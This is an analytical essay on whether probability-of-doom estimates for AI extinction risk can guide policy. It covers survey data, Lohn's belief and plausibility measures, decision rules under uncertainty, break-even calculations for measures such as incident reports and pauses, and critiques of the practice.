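Forecasters usually reply that anyone who makes a decision assumes something about the odds, whether or not they say so. A legislature that rejects a safety law because the danger is "negligible" has made an estimate, but one that nobody can compare with other estimates or check for consistency later. Grace argues similarly in the AI Impacts FAQ that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it carefully is betting on a guess about benefits and harms. She thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide.

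This is right, but stating a guess doesn't improve it. A decision also reveals less than a stated probability. A minister who turns down a law that would be worthwhile only above a 1% risk may think the risk is lower, or may think the law wouldn't work. If the minister stated a probability, other people could see which it is, but that wouldn't give citizens a reason to accept the number, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for.

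Grace also claims, more narrowly, that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. Her surveys show this whether or not their forecasts are accurate. People have often said that nobody in the field is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. In 2023, half of her 2,778 respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. That is well over a thousand published researchers, even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero. The survey that critics often cite against hers also supports this claim. In that survey of more than 4,000 people, only 3% named existential threat as their greatest worry, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, but that is still about 120 people.

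Losing one reason for calm is a reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't favour any particular law. Grace herself treats the numbers as rough, and says the right response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey and told Scientific American that it focused on how much to worry when the field needed careful risk analysis and policies to reduce the risks. He and Grace disagree about the survey's value, but both want more analysis of the risks.

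### Lohn's die

A single probability can also hide how little its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if none of the unseen sides has one, and 4/6 if all three do. Asked for one number, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. You would also say 1/3 if you had seen all six sides and two had stars, although you would then know far more about the die.

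Lohn proposes two other measures from risk analysis. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. An expert's view of catastrophe then has three shares that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

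| View | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert who claims no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert who claims almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Both experts would publish a p(doom) of 25%. Lohn suggests that policymakers could tell them apart by asking not only for the probability but also how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

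The answers also affect how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If they instead assign the rest to safety, one popular rule for combining the estimates gives 4.2%. An official who knew only the 15% and the 20% couldn't tell which result to use.

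Lohn concedes that the rules for combining evidence can give conflicting and sometimes strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may even be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities. The argument for using them is that they show how much analysts don't know.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose someone sells tickets that pay £10 if the die shows a star. At £1, a ticket is worth buying even if the chance is only 1/6, because it then pays £1.67 on average. At £7, it is a bad buy even if the chance is 4/6, because it then pays only £6.67 on average. At any price between £1.67 and £6.67, knowing only that the chance is between 1/6 and 4/6 isn't enough to decide whether to buy.

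At a price of £3, a buyer who plans for the worst case refuses the ticket, because at a chance of 1/6 it loses £1.33 on average. A buyer who wants to keep possible regret small accepts, because refusing could mean missing an average gain of £3.67. Both use the same range of probabilities, and neither has made a mistake. They now disagree about the rule for making decisions rather than the probability.

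A range of 0.1% to 99.7%, like the second expert's, leaves almost every policy dispute unsettled. It does not show whether the risk is high enough to justify a law that is worthwhile only above 1%, or one that needs 90%. A government that planned for the worst case would treat doom as nearly certain because nobody can rule it out. By the same reasoning, it would have to prepare for an alien invasion, a risk on which, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, governments sensibly spend little effort. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures might lead to more aggressive policy, but such a policy would be a response to ignorance more than to evidence of danger.

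A range of estimates is more useful when it is narrow enough that some decisions would be the same at any probability within it. The range from 0.5% to 10%, roughly from the tournament's superforecasters to Hubinger, is still wide, but it is enough to settle quite a few decisions.

### Measures that pass at both 0.5% and 10%

Take a measure that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, in a world of 8.2 billion people:

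expected lives saved = risk × share of the risk removed × 8.2 billion

At a risk of 0.5%, the measure saves about 4 million expected lives, and at 10% it saves about 82 million. Whether it is worth taking depends on its cost. A slowdown in AI could delay new medicines, for example, and spending on AI safety could take money from hospitals. If the measure costs L lives in such ways, it breaks even when the risk is

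L / (share of the risk removed × 8.2 billion)

The shares and costs below are hypothetical and serve only to show how the calculation sorts measures.

| Measure | Share of risk removed | Lives it costs | Break-even risk | Worthwhile at 0.5%? | Worthwhile at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 1% | 10,000 | 0.012% | yes | yes |
| Large safety research programme | 5% | 500,000 | 0.12% | yes | yes |
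| One-year pause in AI development | 10% | 10 million | 1.2% | no | yes |
| Permanent halt | 50% | 300 million | 7.3% | no | yes |

On these figures, a superforecaster and Hubinger could both vote for the first two measures. They would disagree about the pause, but to settle that they would only need to know whether the risk is above 1.2%, because the pause would be justified at 3% as well as at 30%.

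Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserves higher priority. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that would be useful in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards and monitoring. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours distributing defences across society over trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because the second strategy fails if its single chokepoint fails.

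But measures that everyone can accept may not achieve much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that safety advocates, including his own company, concentrated on steps that keep options open or give early warning, such as transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs, and that these are "not enough". In the table, incident reports would reduce a 10% risk only to 9.9%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many of the preparations it recommends may come too late if AI matches human abilities within a few years. A government that adopts only measures that pass at both figures is treating the lower figure as correct when it decides about the pause and the halt.

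### How much of the risk a measure removes

The break-even point depends on the share of the risk removed as much as on the cost, and a p(doom) contains no information about that share. If one country pauses and its rivals carry on, the pause might remove 1% of the risk instead of 10%. The break-even point would then rise from 1.2% to about 12%, and the pause would not be justified even on Hubinger's figure.

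*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book, which would require countries to stop work that materially advances AI toward superintelligence. It lists the consequences of each mistake. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they lose economic, medical and scientific benefits, and may fall behind countries that refuse to sign or cheat. Extinction is plainly the worse outcome, but a government would also need to know how likely each mistake is and whether enough countries would comply.

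The share can even be negative, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If a pause increased the risk by a tenth, it would add about 4 million expected deaths if the risk started at 0.5%, and about 82 million if it started at 10%. A higher p(doom) strengthens the case for a measure that works but also makes a counterproductive one more harmful, so the people who are most worried have the most reason to check whether the measure they support would reduce the risk.

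In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky asks for the probability of doom conditional on an action. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used an asteroid example to explain why. If everyone is certain that humanity would deflect a dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from one is close to zero, but only on the assumption that somebody will work on deflection. In the same way, a low p(doom) may already assume the safety work that a government is thinking of cutting.

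The reader doubted that the approach could work for AI at all, because of the difficulty Christiano met in defining a world without safety efforts. A government doesn't need that imaginary world. It can compare the future with a particular law to the future without it, and include whatever companies would do of their own accord in both:

benefit of the law = P(doom without the law) − P(doom with the law)

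This difference is at least as hard to estimate as p(doom), but it is the one the decision depends on.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A well-known weakness of calculating expected lives is that a tiny chance of saving enough people can outweigh a much likelier benefit. Some people who worry about extinction count everyone who might ever live as well as everyone alive. Suppose that is 10 quadrillion people. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is then worth 10 million expected lives, more than the measure that removes a tenth of a 0.5% risk would save. If the future has infinite value, any chance of saving it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. Anyone who can imagine a new route to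 extinction could use the same reasoning to justify spending a government's whole budget on preventing it.

The main reply is that the published estimates aren't tiny. The figures of 4 million and 82 million count only people alive today, and they come from probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10. Most people would think it sensible to insure a house against a 1-in-200 chance of fire.

This reply works only if the estimates are roughly the right size. Karger's public sample put the risk at 1 in 30 million when answering in the "1 in X" format. At that level, removing a tenth of the risk would save about 27 expected lives, and an expensive programme would be justified only if future generations were counted. Whether the risk is 0.5% or 10% matters little to the objection from tiny probabilities, since neither figure is tiny. The objection becomes serious if both figures are thousands of times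 too high, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.

If governments ignored any probability below some cut-off, their decisions would depend on how they divided the risk. A 1% risk over ten years is about 0.008% a month. With a cut-off of 0.01%, a government that looked at one month at a time would ignore the danger for the whole decade. A better reason to disregard arguments about one-in-a-billion outcomes is that nobody can tell whether a given action would make such an outcome more or less likely. The same doubt applies to a pause in AI development, but people can at least argue about its effects from evidence of how companies and rival countries behave.

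### Talking about the number or about what to do

Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin serious conversations about regulating AI and preventing disaster. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't seriously considered whether that power would come from mainframes or laptops and game consoles.

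A government could know the correct p(doom) and still not know what to prepare for. If most of a 10% risk comes from people who use obedient AI to design plagues, the government should guard laboratories and the materials for making pathogens. If most of it comes from AI systems that escape control, alignment research and ways of shutting systems down matter more. Yudkowsky similarly complains that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what would happen, and he thinks the number's social role is closer to that of an astrological sign.

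Some critics think talk of extinction also draws attention away from more urgent problems. Shendruk points to the AI Incident Database, which has recorded more than 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm, including a fraud in which scammers used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Talk of extinction may well have this effect, but Shendruk doesn't measure it. It hasn't displaced these concerns among researchers, who most often named malicious use, misuse and misinformation as their main worry in the UCL survey. Compulsory incident reports would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

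According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, campaigners convinced the world that climate change and nuclear war were dangerous without centring the debate on specific probabilities. Yet in September, Hubinger's figure reached people whom longer arguments had not. A p(doom) can also quickly show whether someone is confident of safety, confident of disaster or neither, which is enough to start asking why.

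People can pay attention to a forecast without acting on it. In *What makes a good prophecy?*, Harford (2024) recalls a man at a conference asking him whether his forecast would be as good as the previous keynote speaker's. That speaker, a scientist, had warned in the autumn of 2019 of a deadly global pandemic. Harford asked the man whether he had done anything differently because of the warning, already knowing that he hadn't. A minister could avoid the same mistake by writing down, before asking any expert for a p(doom), what the government would do at 0.5% and at 10%. If both plans include the same measure, the government can start on it while the experts are still arguing.
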